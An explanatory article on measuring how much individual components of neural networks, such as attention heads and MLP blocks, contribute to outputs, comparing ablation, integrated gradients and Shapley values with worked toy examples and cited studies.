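# How much does each internal component contribute to a model's output? Ablation compared with integrated gradients and SHAP

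## Components, outputs and what it means to remove a part

Component attribution estimates how much each internal part of a neural network contributed to one of its outputs. The most direct method is ablation, which compares the network's normal output with its output when one part is disabled. Integrated gradients and SHAP were designed to divide an output among parts of the input, such as the words of a prompt or the pixels of an image, but other researchers later applied the same mathematics to parts inside the network. Before using any of these methods, researchers must decide what counts as a part, which number represents the output, and what it means to disable a part.

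### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers called its embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The attention module has several attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token position to another. The MLP block processes each position separately. It expands the list of numbers into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and compresses the result back to the original length. Each entry of the longer list is a neuron.

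None of these parts overwrites what the others have done. Each takes the current list as input and adds its own result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model that researchers often use as a test bed, the final sum at one token position is

embedding + attention₁ + MLP₁ + attention₂ + MLP₂ + … + attention₁₂ + MLP₁₂

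The attention terms can be split further, into one term per head. Transformers are usually described as stacking the results of all heads in a layer into one vector and multiplying it by an output matrix. Elhage and colleagues divided that matrix into one block per head and showed that the product equals the sum of each head's result multiplied by its own block.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Two things complicate reading each component's share off the sum. The first is layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each component uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this as minor because, for a fixed input, the rescaling is close to multiplication by one common factor, which reweights the contributions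 but leaves them additive. The second, more serious complication is that the terms depend on each other. MLP₅ computes its result from a stream that already contains attention₁, so a change to an early head also changes what later components add.

### What counts as a component

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) treats a network as a graph of simple functions and calls each function that has its own parameters a component. The same network can be represented by many such graphs. GPT-2 small has 24 components if the units are whole attention modules and MLP blocks, 156 if the attention modules are split into their 144 heads, and tens of thousands if the MLP blocks are split into neurons. In image networks, a common unit is the convolutional filter, a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image. Shah and colleagues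 counted 2,306 filters in ResNet-18 and 22,720 in the larger ResNet-50. For a vision transformer, they counted each row of a weight matrix as a component, which gave 82,944. In mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, a natural unit is the expert, one of many smaller networks that replace the single MLP block. The model uses only a few experts for any one token.

This choice of granularity determines which components can receive credit. Suppose two heads in the same attention module push the output in opposite directions by equal amounts. An analysis by module correctly shows no net effect, and an analysis by head correctly shows two large effects. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise starting with coarse units and then moving to finer ones.

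### The number to explain

At each position, a language model outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary, roughly 50,000 in GPT-2's case. Attribution requires a single number, called the output measure.

TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for a software library of the same name, has a convenient case. The prompt tells GPT-2 small that John and Mary went to the store, and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model's top guess for the next token is "Mary". The raw score of a token is its logit, and here "Mary" has a logit of 18.09 and "John" one of 15.35. To turn logits into probabilities, the model exponentiates them all and divides each by the total, which gives "Mary" 70.07% and "John" 4.54%. Three output measures now suggest themselves:

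- the logit of "Mary", 18.09;
- the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", 2.74;
- the log-probability of "Mary", the natural logarithm of 0.7007, about −0.36.

They respond differently to the same event. The table works out what each would become under three hypothetical changes to the scores.

| Change to the scores | Logit of "Mary" | Logit difference | Log-probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
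| None | 18.09 | 2.74 | −0.36 |
| Add 10 to every token | 28.09 | 2.74 | −0.36 |
| Add 1 to "Mary" and "John" only | 19.09 | 2.74 | −0.18 |
| Subtract 1 from "John" only | 18.09 | 3.74 | −0.33 |

Logits have no natural zero, so adding 10 to all of them doesn't change the prediction, yet measuring the plain logit would show a large effect. A component that promotes both names equally, perhaps because the sentence calls for a person, raises the log-probability of the correct name but doesn't change the logit difference. A component that only suppresses "John" changes the logit difference by 1 but barely changes the log-probability of the correct name, because the probability of "John" was already below 5%.

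When measures give different results, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. It is close to a linear function of the residual stream, so a component that adds a fixed amount to the stream adds roughly a fixed amount to the logit difference. Probability is not linear in this way. They estimate that raising a logit by 2 can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its starting value. One weakness they note is that the logit difference also rises when damage only makes the model less confident in the wrong answer. The choice of measure can change which parts look important. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) replaced MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL during factual recall and found that those at the last token of the sentence's subject appeared more important when measured by probability than by logit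 difference.

For classifiers, Shah and colleagues use a similar measure, the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the incorrect ones. In the example above, the highest incorrect logit is 15.38, for "the", so the margin would be 2.71. This is almost the same as the logit difference, but it compares "Mary" with a different token.

### Ablation in weights and in activations

Ablating a component means running the model with either the component's value or its weights overridden to remove its normal contribution.

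*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical way to ablate activations. Every head and MLP block gets a gate, a number that multiplies its output just before the output joins the residual stream. A gate of 1 leaves the output unchanged and a gate of 0 removes it, while the learned weights stay the same. Shah and colleagues instead change the weights, setting a filter's parameters to zero and running the altered network. Both approaches can be applied to the same units. *Weight Patching* (2026), for example, intervenes on attention heads and single MLP neurons in both ways.

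Editing a head's weights sometimes has the same effect as overriding its activations. Setting the head's block of the output matrix to zero, for example, is exactly equivalent to closing its gate. But zeroing only the weights that determine where the head attends makes it spread its attention evenly over every position open to it, so it still adds an average to the stream. Overriding activations also allows finer targeting, since an experimenter can override a head at one token position, whereas a change to its weights applies at all of them.

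Whoever overrides an activation has to put something in its place. The usual replacement values are:

- **Zero:** the component adds nothing.
- **Mean:** its average value over a dataset.
- **Resampled value:** its value on another input, drawn at random.
- **Counterfactual value:** its value on a matched input that differs in the relevant detail, such as the same sentence with other names.
- **Noised value:** its own value plus random noise.
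- **Optimised constant:** the fixed value that does the least damage to the model's predictions, a proposal of Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*.

Copying in a value from another run, as the resampled and counterfactual versions do, also goes by the name of activation patching.

As the list shows, ablation takes nothing out of the network. Li and Janson define it as "simulating model inference with the component disabled", and they hold the rest of the model fixed. Later layers still receive a stream of the usual size, but they were trained with the component present, so the sum they now receive may be unlike any that occurred in training. This can happen even when the replacement value is zero. Heimersheim and Nanda note that an activation of zero has no special meaning, and setting a head's output to zero produces an unusual stream if that output is normally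 far from zero. A replacement value can also introduce misleading information. If a head's value comes from a sentence about Alice and Bob, later layers may behave as though those names were in the prompt. In a remark entitled "Ablation is not removal", Shah and colleagues make the general point that an ablation shows the model's response to a particular shift in the activations.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the leave-one-out method for attribution to training data, which deletes an example and retrains the model. If a network were retrained without one of its heads, other parts would probably take over that head's function. Ablation skips the retraining, which makes it practical and arguably better for understanding the existing network.

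An ablation measures both the term a component adds to the sum and that term's effect on later layers. Closing the gate of a head in layer 3, for example, removes the head's term and also changes everything layers 4 to 12 compute from it. One can instead measure only how far the term points towards the target token, and the two results can disagree. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, traced credit backwards through the network without intervening on it. They found that components in the first layer of GPT-2 small received high credit on every prompt, whether or not it contained the task under study. They liken these components to a bias term, a constant that the model adds regardless of the prompt.

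### Inputs, components and averages

Three questions about the "Mary" prediction are easy to confuse. One is which words of the prompt led the model to "Mary"; the second occurrence of "John" is a plausible candidate. Another is which heads and MLP blocks put "Mary" ahead in this sentence. The third is which heads matter, on average, for sentences of this type. The words of a prompt and the parts of a model are different things to score, so Chen and colleagues treat token attribution and component attribution as separate questions about a single prediction.

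The difference between one output and an average causes more trouble, because the experiment looks the same in both cases. Shah and colleagues define their scores for one example at a time, while Li and Janson average over a distribution of inputs. Michel and colleagues also used an average in 2019, when they silenced each of the 144 attention heads of the language model BERT and recorded the drop in accuracy on a task, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts.

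An average can hide large differences between prompts. In a TransformerLens run of GPT-2 small on eight prompts of the John-and-Mary type, the mean logit difference was 3.55, but individual values ranged from 1.72 to 5.77. Swapping the roles of Dan and Sid in one sentence raised the value from 1.72 to 5.28, which made the quantity to divide among the components about three times as large. Averaging can also hide a component's effect. A head that adds 1 to the logit difference on half the prompts and subtracts 1 on the rest would have an average effect of zero. Li and Janson's measure avoids that cancellation because it counts any departure from the intact model's predictions as a loss, but it no longer shows whether the head raised or lowered the logit difference.

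Integrated gradients and SHAP both originally attributed a model's predictions to its input features. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients. One of its requirements is that two networks with identical outputs on every input must get identical attributions, however differently they work inside. This is sensible for inputs, but it means that the original scores contain no information about what each head did. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which likewise assigns a value to each input feature for one prediction.

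The same mathematics can score pixels or attention heads, and Zhang and colleagues argue that attribution to inputs, training data and components uses largely the same techniques. They classify SHAP as a method for input features and Neuron Shapley as its counterpart for components. Scoring a component with SHAP or integrated gradients still requires adapting the method and, as in ablation, choosing what counts as an "absent" component.

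### A five-component example

Real networks are too large to check by hand, so a toy network with five components, A to E, is useful. Its output is

F = 2A + 3BC² + 5·min(1, D+E)

On the input of interest, every component has the value 1 and the output is 2 + 3 + 5 = 10. Ablating a component means setting its letter to 0. When all five are 0, the output is 0.

A contributes on its own, like a term in the residual stream that no later component uses. B and C contribute only together, and the output is nonlinear in C because C is squared. D and E are redundant because either one is enough to reach the cap that the minimum sets on their joint contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda describe joint dependence and redundancy in transformers as AND gates and OR gates. Their example of an OR gate is the backup head, which does little in a normal run but takes over part of another head's work when an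 experimenter ablates that head.

The formula describes this network completely, and it still leaves open how much of the 10 belongs to B.

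## Removing one component at a time

One way to estimate B's share of the toy network's output is to switch B off and measure how far the output falls. This drop is B's single-removal effect, also called its leave-one-out effect.

### The procedure and its cost

For one model and one prompt, the experiment goes as follows.

1. Run the intact model and record the output measure. This is the clean run.
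2. Override one component with the chosen replacement value, run the model again on the same prompt, and record the output measure. Every other component keeps running.
3. Subtract the ablated result from the clean one. A positive difference means that the component raised the output measure, and a negative one means that it held the measure down.
4. Restore the component and repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next one. To get percentages, divide all the effects by a common denominator.

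Removing N components one at a time takes N forward passes on top of the clean run. That is 145 passes per prompt for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, which is feasible on a laptop, and 22,721 passes per image for the 22,720 filters of ResNet-50. Resampling the replacement values multiplies the number of passes, because a single random value gives a noisy result. Averaging over 15 values takes 15 passes per component. Much of the appeal of gradient methods is that they avoid these repeated passes by scoring all components at once.

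### From effects to percentages

In the toy network, the clean output is 10. Setting A to 0 gives 8, setting B or C to 0 gives 7, and setting D or E to 0 leaves the output at 10. The table shows the effects and three common ways of turning them into percentages.

| Component | Effect | Share of clean output | Share of gap between clean and fully ablated run | Share of summed absolute effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
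| A | 2 | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| B | 3 | 30% | 30% | 37.5% |
| C | 3 | 30% | 30% | 37.5% |
| D | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| E | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 8 | 80% | 80% | 100% |

Dividing a component's effect by the clean output makes sense only if zero is a meaningful baseline for that output. A logit difference of zero is a meaningful baseline because it means the model gives "Mary" and "John" equal probability. A log-probability of zero means complete certainty, so the clean value of −0.36 is a poor denominator. For example, a component that raised the log-probability by 0.1 would get a share of −28%.

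The gap between the clean run and a run with everything ablated is usually a better denominator, because it excludes anything the components did not supply, such as the token embedding or a constant. The two columns agree in the toy network only because its fully ablated output is 0. Adding a constant of 10 to the formula would raise the clean output to 20 but leave the gap at 10, so A would account for 10% of the clean output and 20% of the gap.

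In a real model, replacing some components can lower the score more than replacing all of them. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts of the John-and-Mary type, a task called indirect object identification. They replaced the outputs of heads with the outputs from a matched prompt in which no name repeats. Replacing all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68. Replacing only the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as the circuit, the set of components that carries out the task, lowered it by 4.75. With the full gap as the denominator, those 26 heads would account for 129% of the behaviour. The other 118 heads pushed the model towards the right name when the circuit was intact, but towards the wrong name when the circuit was replaced.

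Two heads in the same experiment had large negative effects, −1.25 and −0.83, so removing them improved the answer. Their shares of the 3.68 gap are −34% and −23%. When some shares are negative, the rest can add up to more than 100%. In an extreme case, one component adds 4 to the output and another subtracts 3, so the gap is 1 and the shares are 400% and −300%. The arithmetic is correct, but few readers would consider "400% of the output" a sensible share.

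Dividing by the sum of absolute effects avoids such numbers. The two components would get 57% and 43%, and the shares always total 100% by construction. But this drops the direction of each effect, and restoring the minus sign gives a total of 14%. The denominator also depends on which other components are listed. If D and E had scored 2.5 each in the toy network, the effects would sum to 13 and A's share would fall from 25% to about 15%, although its own effect would still be 2. If an analyst splits a module into two heads with large opposing effects, every other component's share shrinks, even though those components haven't changed.

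These percentages are unstable when the denominator, the logit difference, is small. Individual prompts in the GPT-2 small example had logit differences between 1.72 and 5.77. A head with an effect of 0.5 logits on both the lowest and highest of these prompts would account for 29% of the smaller difference and 9% of the larger. Averaging the two percentages gives 19%, while dividing the summed effects by the summed logit differences gives 13%. When the logits for the two names are nearly equal, the percentages can take almost any value. Effects in logits are safer to compare, and any published percentage should be reported with its denominator.

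### Why the total can be wrong

The effects in the toy example add up to 8 because two errors partly cancel. Removing either B or C eliminates the whole term 3BC², so each is credited with all 3 units and the total counts them twice. Removing either D or E changes nothing, because the other still supplies the same 5 units, so the total omits those units. The total is therefore 10 + 3 − 5 = 8.

Scores can total 100% and still be wrong. If the D and E term were worth 3 instead of 5, the clean output would be 8 and the effects would still be 2, 3, 3, 0 and 0, so they would total exactly 100% despite both errors. Shares of the gap are guaranteed to total 100% only when each component's effect is the same whether or not the others are present. Kadem and Zheng point out that a widely used formal test of explanations, by Jacovi and Goldberg, relies on the same assumption, and that attention heads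 often violate it.

GPT-2 small contains both patterns. In the John-and-Mary task, some early heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Later heads, called S-inhibition heads, use that information to steer attention away from the repeated name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that supplies it with information. In every pair, removing either head reduced the other's effect, by between 0.004 and 0.503 logits. Adding the effects of removing each head alone therefore counts their overlap twice.

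Overlap can be much larger. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. It reports two heads whose separate effects sum to 2.244, while removing both has an effect of only 0.732. At least one of the heads must have a separate effect above 1.1, so removing both did less damage than removing that head alone. The paper calls the pair redundant because their joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The term is confusing here because D and E are also redundant, but their separate effects sum to less than their joint effect.

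The standard example of stand-ins in a language model involves name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three main name movers of GPT-2 small together. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads made up for most of the loss. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

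Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and a single-removal effect of zero in the intact model. D is such a backup, and a sixth component with the value 1 that appeared nowhere in the formula would match it on all three measures. Distinguishing them requires removing another component first; more prompts or more precise measurements wouldn't help. In experiments by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, one backup head had an effect of 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 after the name movers were removed. Another head's effect went from −0.36 to 0.24. Three of the heads labelled "backup" hardly changed, so the label doesn't guarantee this behaviour.

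A coarse output measure exaggerates the problem. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies how models answer questions about an image when it conflicts with what they learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed some of the answers, and for 85.5% of those examples, removing any single head did not change the answer. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%. Counting changed answers would give many of these heads a score of zero, even though removing one of them still moved the logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7, which was too little to change the answer.

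The measured effect also depends on the starting run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the strongest name mover from a normal run caused a loss of 0.294 logits, while restoring its normal output in a run on the altered prompt caused a gain of 2.575. Across all heads in GPT-2 medium, the rankings from the two measurements had a correlation of only 0.15 on this task. Removing a single component measures its contribution when all the others are present, whereas Shapley values average its contribution over every order in which the components could be added.

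### Direct contribution and total effect

Scoring a head by its direct contribution to the logit difference takes much less compute than ablating it. The unembedding matrix has one direction for "Mary" and one for "John", and subtracting the second from the first gives an answer direction. The head's direct contribution is the dot product of its output with this answer direction, after allowing for the final normalisation. A single clean run gives this number for every head.

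*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses terms from causal inference to distinguish a component's direct effect from its total effect. The direct effect is the change in the output when one component changes and all others are held at their original values. The total effect, which ablation measures, also includes the effect of any resulting changes in later components. In the 7-billion-parameter model studied, early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they prepare information for later layers. In the last layers, almost all of the total effect was direct. Ranking components by direct effect therefore favours the last layers.

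How well heads' direct contributions predict the effect of ablating them depends on the task. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M prompts with long runs of the symbols B and C and measured how the balance between them shifted the model's preference between two answer words. For each of four ways of ordering the symbols, they sampled 500 sets of heads, added up the direct contributions in each set, and ablated the set. The correlation between the summed contributions and the measured effect was between 0.841 and 0.923.

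The relationship is strong, but it concerns sets of heads at the final token, where direct contributions should matter most. It also does not limit the error for any one set. Li and colleagues derive a bound in which the error of a normalised score is the error in logits divided by the size of the effect under study. That effect ranged from 0.24 to 3.18 logits across the four orderings, so an error of 0.1 logits would be 42% of the smallest effect and 3% of the largest.

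Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) got a less encouraging result from a classifier, a DeBERTa model that detects prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to hijack a language model. They scored each head by multiplying its direct contribution by two weights, one for the head's share of its layer's output and one for the layer's share of the residual stream. Some heads pushed towards "injection" and others towards "benign", often in the same prompt.

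They then ablated the six highest-ranked heads and tested the model on 30,000 examples. F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, fell by 0.007 to 0.015. For correctly detected attacks, ablating the heads ranked highest by the combined score did the most damage, lowering F1 by 0.014, compared with 0.009 for those ranked highest by direct contribution alone. For correctly cleared prompts, the drop was 0.009 with the combined score and 0.015 with direct contribution, so the extra weights have no consistent advantage. Bouger and colleagues suspect that the rest of the network compensated for the missing heads, but they leave this hypothesis for future work. F1 is also a coarse measure that can miss shifts in the logits.

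### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers, ablation did less damage than the layer's direct effect. They had expected at least as much, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also break later layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a named athlete plays, and replaced each layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts.

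Two changes in later layers accounted for the difference. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later one often increased its contribution, which they named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP blocks that normally lower the logit of the model's top guess also lowered it by less. When they ablated middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the compensation explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes. The model compensated in this way even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables units and that earlier researchers had guessed was the source of such backups.

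Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether self-repair also occurs when only one head is removed and the model is run on ordinary text. They ablated each head of Pythia-1B in turn on a million tokens of its training data, and ran similar tests on other models. They measured self-repair as the direct effect minus the total effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and the logit falls by only 0.2 when the head is ablated, self-repair is 0.3.

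Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied too much between tokens for any simple correction to work. On some tokens there was none, and on others it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Dividing self-repair by the direct effect often produced extreme, meaningless values, again because the denominator was small.

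Part of the effect turned out to be plain arithmetic. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by less and everything that remains counts for more. If r is the old divisor over the new one, then

change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in the head's direct contribution

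Suppose a head contributed 0.5 to a logit of 15 and r is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21, even though no other component has reacted. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They traced another part of the compensation to a few neurons in the last MLP block that normally cancel some of the head's output and cancel less of it once the head is removed.

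The cancelling neurons make it unclear whether direct contribution or total effect is the right measure of a component. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and, whenever it does so, a later neuron subtracts 0.7. The head's direct contribution is 1 and its total effect is 0.3. If the neuron always responds this way, 0.3 is a fair measure of the head's effect, and calling the missing 0.7 "repair" is misleading. If the 0.7 gap instead comes from a spare component that becomes active only after the ablation, 0.3 understates the head's part in the normal run.

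Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested which description fits. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried 52.7% to 56.6% of the effect on the answer. They turned these neurons' true-or-false signal down in steps, from full strength through zero to the opposite answer, and measured what later units contributed at each step. The contribution of a spare that switches on only when the signal is lost would stay flat and then jump. Of the 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 had contributions that followed a straight line, and 52 of those sloped against the signal. Such a unit already counteracts the signal in the normal run, and ablation only removes that counteraction.

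This is good evidence against emergency spares on that task. But it covers only one kind of question, and the researchers chose units whose output directions matched words for truth and falsehood. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line.

Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads there as dormant, but they measured a combined contribution from these heads of 0.57 logits before the ablation and 1.68 after it. Holding the backups at their normal output after removing the name movers lowered the output by a further 0.57 logits, so the backups' response clearly matters. But holding a permanent counterweight at its usual strength would also lower the output, so this test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

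Components often oppose each other in ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to partly oppose the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they scaled one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. In these models, a direct contribution can overstate what reaches the output, because the next layer undoes some of it. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern but still compensates when a component is removed, so the pattern can't fully explain self-repair.

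The amount of repair also depends on model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed the heads that retrieve the correct name and split the difference between direct and total effect into three parts: weaker suppression from the suppressing heads, larger contributions from other components, and the final rescaling. With ten heads removed from GPT-2 XL, these parts restored a total of 0.97 logits, including 0.32 from the suppressing heads and 0.51 from the other components.

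Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models at the point where the removed heads had directly contributed 0.5 logits to the logit difference. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, so the logit difference ended slightly above its normal value. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits was not restored. Measured by ablation, heads with the same direct contribution would get a slightly negative share in the small model and a clearly positive share in the large one.

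## What theory says about integrated gradients, Shapley values and SHAP

Integrated gradients and Shapley values, unlike single removal, average a component's effect over many states of the network, including states in which the other components are partly or completely off. Both give scores that add up to the difference in output between the actual run and a reference run, a property called completeness.

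### The integrated gradients formula

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. Multiplying it by the size of the input gives a quick estimate of that input's contribution. The estimate fails when the output has levelled off, because the gradient is then zero even if the input did a lot to bring the output to that level. Integrated gradients (IG) instead uses the gradient at many points between a reference input x′ and the actual input x. The score of input i is

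IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, all inputs move together in a straight line from the reference to their actual values. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and multiplying by the factor in front converts this rate into an amount. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) suggest a black image as the reference for image networks and an embedding of all zeros for text. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

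Completeness holds because each small step times the gradient at that step gives a small change in the output, and these changes add up to F(x) − F(x′). This requires the gradient to exist at almost every point of the line. The function max(x₁, x₂) doesn't meet this requirement on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the two inputs are tied along the whole line and the function has a kink at every tie. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) note in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the original completeness claim for IG was too general for this kind of reason, and they give a corrected version. The toy network meets the requirement because its only kink on the line is at the halfway point.

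### Carrying the formula to hidden units

Dhamdhere and colleagues wanted to know how much of this credit flows through a given hidden unit y. By the chain rule, an input's effect on the output is the sum of its effects through each unit of a layer. They kept only the term for y, added it up over all inputs, and called the result conductance:

conductance of y = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y × ∂y/∂xᵢ dα

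This form needs the derivative of every hidden unit with respect to every input. Computing these was so slow that Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their experiments to 100 images. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) removed the problem with a short proof.

1. On the straight line, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the rate at which input i changes with α, or dxᵢ/dα.
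2. This rate is constant, so it can go inside the integral together with the sum over inputs.
3. The factor ∂F/∂y is the same for every input, which leaves the sum of ∂y/∂xᵢ × dxᵢ/dα. By the chain rule, that sum is dy/dα.

The result is

conductance of y = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y × dy/dα dα

This is the formula for integrated gradients along a general path, with the hidden layer treated as the input. To compute it, one runs the model on a series of inputs between the reference and the actual one, multiplies the gradient at y by the change in y since the previous run, and adds up the products. This takes about as much compute as ordinary IG.

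The reference for y is its activation on the reference input. Its path is the curve it follows as the input moves in a straight line, and this curve can reverse direction. Suppose the output is the product of two hidden units, P and Q, which are both 0 on the reference input and both 1 on the actual input. P first rises to 2, then Q rises to 1, and then P falls back to 1. P's rise has no effect because Q is still 0. Q's rise lifts the output from 0 to 2, and P's fall lowers it to 1. The conductances are 2 for Q and −1 for P. They add up to the correct total of 1, but P's score is negative even though ablating P would lower the output from 1 to 0.

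In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) describe a common shortcut for language models, which multiplies a unit's total change in activation by the average gradient. If the three moves in the example take equal time, the shortcut gives P 0.5 and Q 1.5, which add up to 2 instead of 1. They call the shortcut mathematically incorrect, but found that it agrees strongly with conductance on a benchmark of language-model tasks. They take this as a sign that activations in these models change at a fairly steady rate along the path.

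A third score leaves out the change in activation. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) defines the internal influence of a unit as the average of ∂F/∂y over any distribution of inputs the analyst chooses, such as a single image, all images of cats, or the points on the line between a reference and an actual input. The analyst also chooses the output measure. When the output measure was the score of "sports car" minus the score of "convertible", the most influential filter in one layer of an image network responded to the car's hard top.

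Internal influence is the rate at which the output changes with a component, while conductance is the amount of the output's change that comes through that component. If the output is 2y and y goes from 0 to 10, the influence of y is 2 and its conductance is 20. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that influence can have the wrong sign. If y = −x, the output equals y, and x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls by 1, but the influence of y is +1. Leino and colleagues reply that this matters only to someone who already requires completeness. They see no reason to require it of a measure of sensitivity, and they note that some standard indices of voting power are not complete either. Both positions are reasonable, but only conductance can give a component's share of the output, because a share is an amount.

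A path can also change the components directly instead of the input. Arora and colleagues describe one in which every component has a gate. A gate set to 0 passes the component's value from a reference run, and a gate set to 1 passes the value the component normally computes. All the gates move from 0 to 1 at the same rate.

| Score | What moves | Reference point | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | The input, in a straight line | Activations on the reference input | Full output change, once for each layer |
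| Internal influence | Nothing, or the input along a chosen path | None, or the start of the path | No fixed total |
| IG on gates | All gates, from 0 to 1 | All components ablated | Full output change, once for the whole network |

The last column matters for percentages. Conductances total 100% in layer 3 and again in layer 4 because the same credit flows through both, so adding them across layers counts it twice. Even within one layer, the total is 100% only if everything passes through the units being counted. In a transformer, the residual stream's skip connections carry information past every attention module and MLP block. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, traced the most influential routes through BERT by averaging gradients along a line that started from the mask token's embedding. Those routes passed through skip connections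 about three times as often as through attention heads. The conductances of one layer's heads can therefore add up to much less than the full change in the output.

### Shapley values with components as players

Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group among its members. To apply it to a network, treat each component as a player and let v(S) be the output measure when the components in the set S run normally and all others are ablated. The Shapley value of component i, out of n components, is

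φᵢ = Σ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The bracket is the effect of switching i on when exactly the components in S are already on. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which the components in S come first and i comes next. Put simply, one switches the components on one at a time in a random order, records how much the output changes when i comes on, and averages over all orders.

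The reference point for Shapley values is the fully ablated network, and the replacement value defines what it means for a component to be "off". Shapley values based on zero ablation therefore measure something different from those based on mean ablation, even in the same network.

Shapley proved that only this formula meets four requirements. The scores must add up to the total. Two components with the same effect in every combination must get equal scores, and a component that never has an effect must get zero. Scores must also be additive across output measures, so a head's score for the logit difference equals its score for the logit of "Mary" minus its score for the logit of "John".

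An exact calculation needs the output for every possible set of components, which takes 32 runs for the toy network and about 2 × 10⁴³ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Researchers therefore estimate the values from a sample of orderings of the components.

### Scores for the toy network

For the toy network, we take the fully ablated state as the reference and scale all five components together from 0 to 1. The table compares the results with the effects of removing each component alone.

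| Component | Single removal | Gradient × activation | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 8 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

All four methods agree on A because its effect is always 2, whatever the others are doing.

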